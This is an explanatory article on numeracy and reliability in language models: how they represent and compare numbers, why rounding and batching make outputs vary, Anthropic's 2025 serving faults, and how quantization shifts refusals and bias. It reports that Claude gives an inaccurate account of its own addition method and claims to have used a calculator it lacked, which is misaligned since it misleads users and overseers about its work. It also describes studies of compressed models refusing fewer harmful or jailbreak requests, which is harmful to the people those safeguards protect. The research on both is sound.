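A low score also doesn't prove that the information is missing. The transformer scored only 63.5 for period 5, although a number's last digit determines its remainder after division by 5. The probe has to put numbers ending in 2 and 7 in the same group, and they may lie far apart. The probe sees only the LSTM's embeddings, so the LSTM might still work out remainders in later layers. A high score doesn't prove that a model uses the remainder, which is why the swapping experiments in GPT-J are important.

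### Where the circles come from

Changing the training text had a large effect even with the same architecture. Fu and colleagues replaced every number with a random one, while keeping how often each number appeared overall. The transformer's spikes hardly changed, but the probe's score fell to chance. When they instead replaced the numbers with sequences from other documents, the score for period 10 fell from 85 to 29. So the transformer learns remainders partly from the words around a number and partly from other numbers nearby.

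The periods 2, 5 and 10 come from people writing numbers in base 10, not from the transformer architecture. Networks trained on addition in base 15 developed usable structure for periods 3, 5 and 15 instead.

The tokenizer can also affect how a network represents numbers. Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits and were split into several tokens, probe scores for periods 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect with both optimizers. When every number and answer fitted into one token, the scores stayed close to chance, and the spikes varied with the optimizer and the starting weights.

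The proposed explanation depends on what the network has to predict. Suppose it adds 600 and 700 as the last three digits of two longer numbers. The answer's last token is 300, and the extra thousand is carried into the token before it. The network therefore has to learn to wrap around at 1,000, which favours representing numbers on a circle. In the single-token problems, no answer exceeded 999, so nothing wrapped around. This gives a specific reason to expect circles from one way of splitting numbers into tokens but not from another. The argument doesn't carry over directly to ordinary language models, which can also learn about remainders from text.

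### How Claude adds, and how it explains it

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers such as 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They found two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the answer and one that computes its last digit. If the first path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, for example, and the second gives a last digit of 5, the answer must be 95.

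The second path works partly like a lookup table. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a feature that becomes active when the numbers being added end in 6 and 9, and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. This resembles both the bag of heuristics and the combination of coarse and fine clocks, so it doesn't show which description is better. Anthropic's method captures only part of the computation, and there may be other paths.

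An earlier study, *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024), tested a different model, Llama-3-8B, on adding several numbers at once. Most of the model's wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, and about 80% had just one wrong digit, often not the last. These errors fit well with separate calculations for different digits. If the model instead stored each number as a single approximate value, it should mostly miss by small amounts such as 1 or 2.

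When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it described the method taught at school: add the 6 and the 9, carry the one, then add the tens. The researchers had found a different method inside the model. This is probably because Claude learned to explain addition from explanations that people wrote, but learned to add by having to predict the answers, and nothing in this training requires its explanation to match its method.

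A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence of how it works. The model may have no access to the process that produced the answer, so the description isn't necessarily a deliberate lie. Claude also gave this explanation after it had answered, when the explanation could no longer affect the answer. But even the steps a model writes before its answer may not match what it did. Anthropic found that Claude's steps matched its internal calculation for the square root of 0.64, but for the cosine of 23,423, Claude claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have.

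### Why 9.11 seemed larger than 9.8

In 2024, people noticed that many chatbots gave 9.11 as larger than 9.8. The popular explanation is that the tokenizer causes the error. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a version of it for 9.11 and 9.9, which many tokenizers split into [9][.][11] and [9][.][9]. In this account, the model compares the last tokens and picks 9.11 because 11 is more than 9.

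This explanation predicts errors whenever the smaller decimal has the larger whole number after the point. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, tested five such pairs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model made the mistake with 9.8 and 9.11, and with 10.9 and 10.11, but correctly compared 8.7 with 8.12, 7.9 with 7.85 and 3.4 with 3.25. Both failures involve a number that ends in .11. Five pairs aren't many, but this suggests something about particular numbers matters more than how the tokenizer splits decimals in general.

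Llama's comparison of 9.8 and 9.11 also depended on the prompt format, and was wrong every time in one format and right every time in another. Sandoval ran each format 1,000 times, but at a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, so the runs are closer to one result per format than to 1,000. The paper also contradicts itself about which format worked, and its account of the mechanism has similar problems. The finding that the answer depends on the format is more credible than the explanation for it.

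In October 2024, Meng, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, an AI research lab, looked at which neurons were active when a Llama model compared such numbers, and found that some were associated with Bible verses. When they switched these neurons off, accuracy on number comparisons rose by 21 percentage points. The association could explain some of the errors, because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. The tokenizer stayed the same, so at least part of the problem came from what the model had learned to associate with the numbers. Bible verses may not be the only cause, since 9.11 also comes after 9.8 in software versions and numbered sections.

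The error also occurs in models that the popular explanation doesn't fit. Qwen gives each digit its own token, so 9.11 becomes [9][.][1][1]. If Qwen compared the first tokens after the point, it would compare 1 with 8 and get the right answer. But in an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B reasons in writing that "11 is greater than 8" and chooses 9.11, so it has combined the two digits and compared the decimal parts as whole numbers.

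Writing out the steps helps if the model uses the right rule. In *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025), a much smaller reasoning model, also based on Qwen, compares 8.11 with 8.9 by rewriting 8.9 as 8.90, and answers correctly. Together, the two examples show that a model with single-digit tokens can make this mistake or avoid it. Because there is only one example per model, and the numbers differ, they don't show how often either model is right.

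Models can also make mistakes when the tokenizer doesn't split the numbers. Levy and Geva asked Llama-3-8B to compare whole numbers below 1,000, each a single token, that differed in only one digit. It was wrong for 6% of pairs that differed in the units, 3% of those that differed in the tens and 8% of those that differed in the hundreds. A model that compared numbers by their overall size should make the fewest errors when the hundreds differ, because those numbers are at least 100 apart.

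Leading models now make few errors on simple comparisons. Kreitner and colleagues asked eight leading models from 2025 to find the largest or smallest of two to five numbers, with up to 15 significant digits. Every model scored at least 95.8%, with or without extended reasoning. Some models had more trouble choosing the interval that contains a number, and Llama 4 Maverick got only 76% of those questions right. On the largest-or-smallest task, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads one digit per token, scored 100% without reasoning. GPT-5, whose tokens hold up to three digits, scored 98.8% with minimal reasoning, so developers evidently could fix most of these errors without switching to single-digit tokens.

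## Rounding errors and answers that change between runs

While a model works out 36 + 59, the chip it runs on performs billions of additions and rounds many of the results. This rounding makes the model's answers vary from run to run, even with random sampling switched off. The variation has no consistent direction, and it doesn't necessarily make the answers unreliable.

### Why order matters in bf16

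Because bf16 has steps of 2 just above 256, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256 but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Addition is associative in ordinary arithmetic, meaning that the grouping doesn't affect the total, but not in computer arithmetic with a limited number of digits. Finer formats make the differences smaller but don't eliminate them. Between 256 and 512, the 16-bit format fp16 has steps of 0.25, and the 32-bit format fp32 has steps of about 0.00003. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders in 64-bit arithmetic gave 102 different totals, all extremely close to the exact answer of zero.

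### How other users' requests change an answer

A server groups requests from different users into a batch because running them together is much more efficient. The batch size depends on how busy the server is and can affect the order in which numbers are added.

Each layer of the network computes many long sums, which the chip divides among its processors. With a large batch, there are enough sums to keep every processor busy, so each processor can compute whole sums. With a small batch, some processors would otherwise be idle, so the software may split each sum into parts and add up the partial results. If the sum is 256 + 1 + 1, a single processor working from left to right in bf16 gets 256. If one processor takes the 256 and another adds the two 1s, the total is 258.

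Such differences are usually much smaller than this. They pass through the remaining layers and slightly change the scores of the possible next tokens. If two tokens are nearly tied for first place, they can swap. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show a case in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* where "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same model on the same question, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The model then continued from a different word, so the rest of the answer could change too.

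The other users' text doesn't leak into the answer. Only the size of the batch matters here, not what the other requests contain.

Answers vary between runs because the server processes requests in batches, and a user can't control how many other people are using it. If the server received exactly the same requests in the same batches, it would give the same answers. Another common explanation is that processors finish in an unpredictable order and the chip adds their results as they arrive. But a normal forward pass doesn't use operations that depend on which processor finishes first. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

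The lab also asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, so at this point the rounding changed the answer without making it better or worse.

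It's hard to predict which batch sizes will change a model's answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of one prompt on Qwen3-8B. The model gave the same answer when the prompt was run alone and in batches of 32 and 128, but in a batch of eight the answer was different from the 58th token onward. Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities varied less with larger batches, whereas *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that they varied more. These results don't necessarily conflict, because different software may split the sums differently.

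The effect of batch size also depends on the length of the text. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, tested a small Qwen2.5 model in bf16 with inputs of several lengths. With 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the top two scores at more than half of the positions, but a batch of 32 changed none. With 512 tokens, no batch size changed anything, so a test at only that length would have missed the problem.

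### Which tokens are fragile

If rounding causes the changes, a finer number format should reduce them by a predictable amount. The fp16 format keeps three more binary digits than bf16, so its rounding errors should be 2³ = 8 times smaller. The fp32 format keeps another 13, so its rounding errors should be 2¹³ = 8,192 times smaller than those of fp16.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty checked this by running the same model in all three formats on one type of GPU. At 32,640 positions, they compared the model's scores for a text run alone with its scores for the same text in a batch of 32. Running a text alone twice never changed the top token.

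| Format | Smallest change in the gap between the top two scores | 99.9% of changes were no larger than | Positions where the top token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 0.000001 | 0.000055 | 0 |
| fp16 | 0.0078 | 0.047 | 45 |
| bf16 | 0.0625 | 0.375 | 320 |

The smallest changes differ by exactly the predicted factors of 8 and 8,192. This is very strong evidence because the prediction was based only on the number of digits and could easily have been wrong.

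The gap also shows which tokens are at risk. In another fp16 test of this model, all 62 changes occurred where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of positions. In bf16, the token almost never changed in this model when the gap was larger than 0.375, which corresponds to the first token being about 1.5 times as probable as the second. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared outputs across number formats and also found that the gap mattered most. The error that built up over the model's layers didn't distinguish the steps where the token changed from the others.

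Even a small risk per token adds up over a long answer. The 320 changes in bf16 are about 1% of positions. If every token had an independent 1% chance of changing, half of all answers would diverge within 69 tokens, and almost none would stay the same for 1,000. In practice, the risk varies between tokens. It is higher at the start of a sentence, where a model has many good options, than at the end of a well-known date, where it has only one.

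Once two answers to the same request differ, they usually stop matching. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and again on a busy server. The first few hundred tokens were often identical, but after the first difference most answers had almost no further stretch of matching tokens. This comparison makes the answers look more different than they are because it matches tokens by position, so one extra word near the start can make everything after it count as different.

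### How much test scores vary

Yuan and colleagues studied how this affects test results. They ran four models of seven or eight billion parameters, two of them reasoning models, with random sampling off. They used two types of GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32, which gave 12 set-ups for each number format.

The table shows results on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems. The standard deviation measures how far the results typically lie from their average across the 12 set-ups. For length, the table gives the standard deviation averaged over the problems.

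| Model | Accuracy in bf16 (points) | Accuracy in fp16 | Accuracy in fp32 | Answer length in bf16 (tokens) | Answer length in fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 0 |

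The reasoning models varied far more. They write much longer answers, which gives them more chances to diverge, and their top two tokens are often very close in probability. A chain of thought therefore increases this variation, even though it makes letter counting more reliable.

The study's headline figure, a standard deviation of 9 points, is large in large part because AIME is a small test. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so 9 points is less than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. Still, a researcher who compares two models on AIME using one run of each could easily mistake a difference between servers for a difference between models.

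The study also gives the first model's scores in six set-ups with A100 GPUs, which show whether bf16 makes a model worse. The averages below come from those scores. The three LiveCodeBench tests measure programming.

| Test | Average in fp32 | Average in bf16 | Range in bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 43.3% | 45.6% | 36.7–53.3% |
| MATH500 | 86.8% | 86.7% | 85.4–88.6% |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 73.5% | 72.7% | 69.8–74.2% |
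| LiveCodeBench, medium | 30.4% | 28.9% | 27.2–32.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 5.3% | 6.2% | 5.7–7.3% |

The bf16 average was higher than the fp32 average on two tests and lower on three. On AIME, the model solved 13 problems in every fp32 run and between 11 and 16 in bf16. These results show no consistent loss of accuracy from bf16, though they can't rule out a small overall one. Permanently storing a model's weights in fewer bits is different because it changes the model itself.

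Refusals of harmful requests show a similar pattern. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) compares models' answers across batch sizes. After a correction to the scoring, 26 of the changed answers had moved in the unsafe direction and 18 in the safe direction. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. Most of the changes may also have been scoring errors. People who read 63 candidate cases found only 17 real changes in behaviour. The rest came from the automatic scoring, which could, for example, count a reworded refusal as a change.

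Averaging over many runs reduces the variation. With random sampling on, the first model's average AIME score in bf16 had a standard deviation across set-ups of 1.7 points with 16 runs per problem and 0.4 points with 64. Yuan and colleagues recommend reporting such averages with error bars, or using fp32 for a single run without sampling.

### Making answers repeatable

Running everything in fp32 makes changes between runs rare, but it takes about twice as much memory and time as bf16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. LayerCast used 34% less memory than full fp32, and fewer than 3.4% of its answers diverged.

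LayerCast makes the errors smaller but doesn't fix the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab's batch-invariant software instead adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size, even if that leaves some processors idle. With this software, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but it was slower. A test with 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that a later version for SGLang, a widely used program for running models, reduced the extra time from 61.5% to 34.35%.

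The slowdown can be larger when only a few users need repeatable answers. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together in SGLang and measured 931 tokens per second. When one request needed a repeatable answer, all 11 had to use the slower method, and the rate fell to 415 tokens per second.

An alternative, LLM-42, first generates the answer the fast way. It then recomputes recent tokens in groups of a fixed size, so the order of addition is always the same. If a recomputed token differs from the original, LLM-42 discards the original and everything after it, then continues from the recomputed token. It checks only the requests that need repeatable answers. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. When every request needed checking, it recomputed up to 11% of the tokens, depending on the type of text.

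Since near-ties cause the changes, software can also check only those. *MarginGate* (2026) made answers fully repeatable by rechecking 18.6% of the steps for Llama-3.1-8B and 15.1% for Qwen2.5-14B. Du and Khan tried a method that takes less compute, recomputing only the final scores in fp32 when the top two were close. This raised the share of answers that matched exactly across number formats by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of GPU, but it stopped helping with batches of eight or more.

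Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained the model to put a wider margin between its first choice and the alternatives, instead of changing the software. This reduced the share of diverging answers from 53.8% to 38.1%. But accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points, and rounding errors could flip the remaining near-ties as easily as before.

Most of these methods make answers repeatable only on one type of GPU. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of addition for the largest calculations in the network, which then gave identical bits on three types of GPU. Their system ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. They also found a source of variation unrelated to rounding. Llama 3.2's standard prompt includes the current date, so the model received different prompts when tests ran past midnight.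 This alone made answers to as many as 37.6% of the prompts differ between GPUs.

### The Claude faults of 2025

In August and September 2025, many users complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) attributes this to three separate faults that overlapped.

The first fault, on August 5, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for a longer context window. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% at its peak on August 31. The second, on August 25, was a configuration error on Google's TPU chips that sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. This could put Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer, or obvious syntax errors in code.

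The third fault also affected TPUs and involved number formats. To choose a token, Claude's software keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of typically 99% or 99.9%, and draws one at random. The model calculated these probabilities in bf16, but the TPU's processors work in fp32. To save time, the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chip, moved some steps to fp32. As a result, different steps could give different results for which token was the most probable.

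As a simplified example, suppose the best token has a probability of 0.7003 in fp32, which rounds to 0.6992 in bf16. If one step computes the highest probability as 0.7003, and another keeps only tokens whose bf16 probability is at least that high, the second step removes the best token.

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at a temperature of 0, and they added a workaround. In late August 2025, they rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround because they thought they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in the compiler. To save time, the software used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which should have made mistakes only among the least likely ones. For some batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and could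 drop the most probable token.

Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), lists Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 as affected by a fault from August 26 to September 5, and a later update adds Opus 3. Anthropic restored the earlier code, then switched to an exact method of finding the top tokens and moved more of the calculation to fp32.

Users couldn't see any of this. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* quotes one who found Claude "significantly dumber" and complained that it ignored its own plan. In its first notice, about a faulty update that affected its Opus models, Anthropic mentioned "lower intelligence, malformed responses or issues with tool calling", as Willison (2025) noted. Some people suspected that the company was secretly saving money, perhaps by running a compressed model. Anthropic said it never deliberately reduces quality.

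The engineers couldn't identify the cause from the text of the answers alone. If the software drops the best token, the model continues with another one, and the result may be an odd word, a bug in a program or a good sentence. A weaker model or an unlucky random draw could produce the same text. The three faults also caused different symptoms on different hardware, and the same prompt could fail once and work the next time. The compiler fault appeared or disappeared depending on whether the engineers had switched on debugging tools.

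Anthropic's tests missed the problem too, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. In a passage Willison quotes, the company adds that its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine.

Someone who knew that the system mixed two number formats could have predicted that its parts would sometimes rank close probabilities differently, but not that Claude would get worse, because that depended on how the software handled the mismatch. Ordinary rounding swaps two tokens with nearly equal probabilities, whereas the compiler fault could remove a token that was much more probable than the alternatives. If an answer changes at a token like that, rounding alone is unlikely to be the cause.

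Similar complaints returned in the spring of 2026, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three changes to the product caused them and that the model's weights were unaffected. It would therefore have been wrong to blame rounding because the complaints resembled those of 2025. Willison (2026) describes one of the three causes, a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning during a session and made it seem forgetful and repetitive.

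## Compressing a model and its refusals and biases

Quantization rounds a model's weights once, and every later run uses the rounded weights. A 4-bit copy is about a quarter the size of a 16-bit original, so people can run it on a laptop or phone. Whoever makes the copy usually checks that it is still capable, but often doesn't check whether it still refuses the same requests.

Suppose a model contains the weights 0.70, 0.31 and −0.12, and its compressed copy can store only multiples of 0.1. The copy's weights are then 0.70, 0.30 and −0.10. If each model multiplies its weights by inputs of 1, 2 and 5 and adds up the results, the original gets 0.72 and the copy gets 0.80. With inputs of 1, 5 and 1, the copy's result is too low, 2.10 rather than 2.13. The copy makes the same error every time it receives the same inputs, so these errors, unlike noise between runs, can push the answers to one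 kind of prompt consistently in one direction.

Four bits allow 16 values, for example −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1. Eight bits would divide the same range into steps of about 0.006, and three bits into steps of about 0.21. Real formats usually give each small group of weights, often 64, its own step size.

Two copies of a model with the same number of bits can contain very different errors. The simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest available value. AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to choose values that change the model's calculations less. The program llama.cpp offers formats such as Q4_K_M, which keep some parts of the model at higher precision. SmoothQuant also rounds activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. The bit counts in labels are also imprecise. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) measured a "2-bit" version of Qwen3.6-27B at 2.79 bits per weight and a "4-bit"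 version at 5.24.

### Fewer refusals, similar quality

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 45 compressed versions of six models of one to seven billion parameters with the least compressed version of each. The quality tests measured how coherent the models' text was and how closely it matched reference answers. The safety tests covered harmful requests, truthfulness and stereotypes. Kadadekar flagged a version if its quality fell by no more than two points while its refusal rate fell by at least ten. Nine versions met both conditions, and a tenth missed the quality limit by 0.12 points.

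The table includes all ten. An AI judge decided what counted as a refusal for the last column.

| Format | Nominal bits | Versions tested | Flagged | Largest change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 2 | 6 | 2 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
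| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The number of bits did not predict refusals. Q4_K_M, AWQ and GPTQ use similar numbers of bits, but the largest change in refusals was about 20 times bigger for AWQ and GPTQ than for Q4_K_M.

The size of these effects is uncertain. The paper's headline figures go up to 68 points, for Llama 3.2 1B with GPTQ, but they use a different count of refusals, apparently from a program that searches for typical refusal phrases. The program and the judge disagreed by as much as 65 points on one version. By the judge's count, the Q3_K_S version wouldn't have been flagged, because no refusal rate in that format changed by as much as ten points.

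It is also odd that Llama 3.2 1B's main quality score rose by more than eight points with both AWQ and GPTQ, since rounding the weights shouldn't improve a model that much. Kadadekar ran these versions in different software from the llama.cpp ones, so some of the difference in refusals could come from something like prompt formatting.

Quantization sometimes reduced general ability as well as safety. Qwen2.5-1.5B did much worse on both when quantized with AWQ or GPTQ, and ordinary quality checks would catch such a failure.

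### Stereotyped answers at three bits

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, used BBQ, a test that asks about people from different social groups. A question might mention an older and a younger person and ask which one struggled with a phone, without giving enough information to tell. The right answer in that case is "unknown".

They asked three models 12,148 such questions about age, gender, race, religion and social class, five times each, at 16, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits. The table covers questions that the original model never answered with the stereotype. It shows how many of them the compressed model answered that way at least once. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a sample of text, so an increase means worse predictions.

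| Model | Newly stereotyped, 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Rise in perplexity, 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |

Perplexity and stereotyped answers both got much worse between four and three bits, so Rath and Maliakkal are only partly right that standard quality measures miss the new stereotypes. But perplexity is a poor guide to which model will gain the most stereotyped answers. Although Mistral's perplexity rose the least at three bits, its share of questions with newly stereotyped answers was almost three times Qwen's.

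The reported averages imply that the newly stereotyped questions got the stereotyped answer in about 90% of runs at three bits, as one would expect from a fixed error rather than from random variation alone. But the table counts changes in only one direction. On questions where the original always gave the stereotyped answer, the 3-bit models gave it only about 71% of the time. Overall, stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%.

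Rath and Maliakkal conclude that the models lost the ability to withhold judgment and fell back on stereotypes from their early training. The drop in "unknown" answers from 76.4% to 63.1% fits the first part of that conclusion well. The second part fits less well, because only 6.7 of the 13.3 points that "unknown" lost went to the stereotyped answer, and the rest went to the other person. That is about what would happen if the models picked one of the two people at random. Among answers that named a person, the stereotyped share fell from 74% to 66%.

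*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) splits stereotyped answers in the same way, into how often a model answers by naming someone and how often it then picks the stereotype. Training the model to write in a different style mostly changed how often it answered. Han warns that the second figure can't isolate a model's preferences, because the model answers a different set of questions before and after the change. The 74% and 66% here have the same limitation. Compression clearly made the models answer questions they should have left open, but these figures give little reason to think it made them more prejudiced.

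### Where little changed

Ferrara's results for Qwen3.6-27B, a newer and larger model, were very different. Its compressed versions refused about 98% of directly harmful requests and answered about 97% of the ambiguous BBQ questions correctly, even at 1.13 bits per weight. At that level of compression, its score on a general knowledge test had fallen from 95.2% to 87.7%, so its ability declined before its refusals or its BBQ accuracy did.

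Ferrara also asked open-ended questions, which the model could answer with or without stereotypes. The paper's abstract calls increased bias the main side effect of quantization, but the body treats the increase as unproven. One AI judge found stereotypes in 23.8% of answers at four bits, 26.7% at two and 26.6% at one. Another, from the same family as the tested model, found far fewer, though the rate rose from 4.2% to 7.8%. A second set of prompts gives better evidence of an increase. Between four and two bits, the rate of biased continuations rose from 13.5% to 23.0% according to the first judge, and from 3.5% to 21.9% according to the second.

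The model's size may not explain its stable refusals. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) tested 50 compressed versions of ten models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 13 sets of questions about bias and found no consistent advantage for larger models. Even where a model's average score showed no significant change, up to 21% of individual answers switched between biased and unbiased. Compression significantly changed about 2% of the averages at eight bits and 9% to 13% at four, with about as many increases as decreases.

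Hua and colleagues found almost no change in average scores on BBQ, which seems to contradict Rath and Maliakkal. One reason is that Hua and colleagues didn't test compression to three bits, where most of the damage occurred. Another is that they chose the model's answer by calculating the probability it assigned to the wording of each option. The probability of "unknown" was near zero even before compression, so the model almost never chose it and compression could hardly make that choice rarer.

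Attention also stores keys and values for earlier text, and developers can round these instead of the weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports refusal rates for 320 harmful requests. Gemma-2-9B refused 72.8% of them without rounding, 73.1% at four bits and 71.6% at three, but only 13.4% at two. Llama-3.1-8B refused 65.3% without rounding, 76.6% at three bits and 34.7% at two. A developer who tested Llama only at three bits might have concluded that rounding made it more cautious.

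### Reasoning and moral choices

von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, measured reasoning, bias, safety and ethics in the same compressed models. GSM8K contains school-level maths problems and MATH-500 contains harder ones. The last two columns show scores as a percentage of the original's.

| Model and method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BBQ | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 76.8% | 30.2% | 79.2% | 100 | 100 |
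| SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 73.1% | 24.0% | 56.8% | 102 | 96 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 73.3% | 22.0% | 76.1% | 98 | 100 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 71.6% | 19.8% | 72.9% | 84 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 86.7% | 75.6% | 83.1% | 100 | 100 |
| SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 85.8% | 74.0% | 72.6% | 96 | 100 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 86.6% | 72.2% | 84.6% | 93 | 100 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 86.6% | 72.6% | 78.4% | 87 | 100 |

In both models, the 8-bit method, SmoothQuant, worsened BBQ results more than either 4-bit method did, probably because it also rounds activations. On MATH-500, the harder set of maths problems, Llama lost 6 to 10 points and Qwen lost 2 to 3. The set has only 500 problems, so Qwen's losses could be chance.

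Small models usually lose more accuracy when quantized. Quantizing Qwen3-0.6B to four bits lowered its GSM8K score from 41.3% to 34.2% with GPTQ and to 30.1% with AWQ. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 88.0% to 86.7% with GPTQ and to 85.4% with AWQ.

Below four bits, the method matters even more. *Robust Ultra Low-Bit Post-Training Quantization via Stable Diagonal Curvature Estimate* (2026) reports scores out of 10 for Qwen3-14B on a conversation test that includes maths and reasoning. The original model scored 7.54. The AWQ versions scored 7.46 at four bits and 6.89 at three, while the GPTQ versions scored 6.95 and 0.97. Yet the 3-bit GPTQ version had better perplexity than the 3-bit AWQ version.

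Moral choices hardly changed at four-bit precision. The ethics score combines moral judgments, choices of action and the model's awareness of its own role. Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, including some that removed weights altogether, the ethics score closely followed general performance, while the safety score was unrelated to it. One possible reason is that many of the ethics questions have conventional answers, which a model can still give after compression if it keeps its knowledge. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a model would do in a hard case.

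*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) also found that quantization can affect accuracy and refusals by different amounts. When quantized to four bits, Qwen2.5-7B was among the models that best kept their accuracy on medical questions, but its refusal rate on harmful medical requests fell the most, by 17.8%.

### Testing the rounding errors themselves

A compressed model might refuse less because of its particular rounding errors, or because any disturbance of that size would weaken its refusals. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, designed an experiment to distinguish these two explanations.

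Simple rounding to four bits changed the behaviour of two of the three small models, in opposite directions. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of 400 harmful requests written to get around refusals, down from 45.0%. Qwen2.5-3B continued harmful replies that Kaya had started for it 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

Kaya then changed the original weights in other ways. One version reversed every rounding error, which in the example above would turn 0.31 into 0.32 and −0.12 into −0.14. Six other versions used random errors of the same overall size, some made by shuffling the real errors.

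| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B continues harmful replies (points) | Llama-3.2-3B complies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| The same errors reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Random errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |

These results are good evidence that the particular errors matter. Reversing the errors reversed the direction of the change, and the random errors had little effect on average. All three rows should look alike if the models were only reacting to being disturbed. Halving the real errors also roughly halved the effect in Llama, to 5.8 points. The reversed results aren't statistically significant on their own, though each differs clearly from the result with the real errors. There were also only six random versions, and one of them lowered Llama's compliance by 7.3 points.

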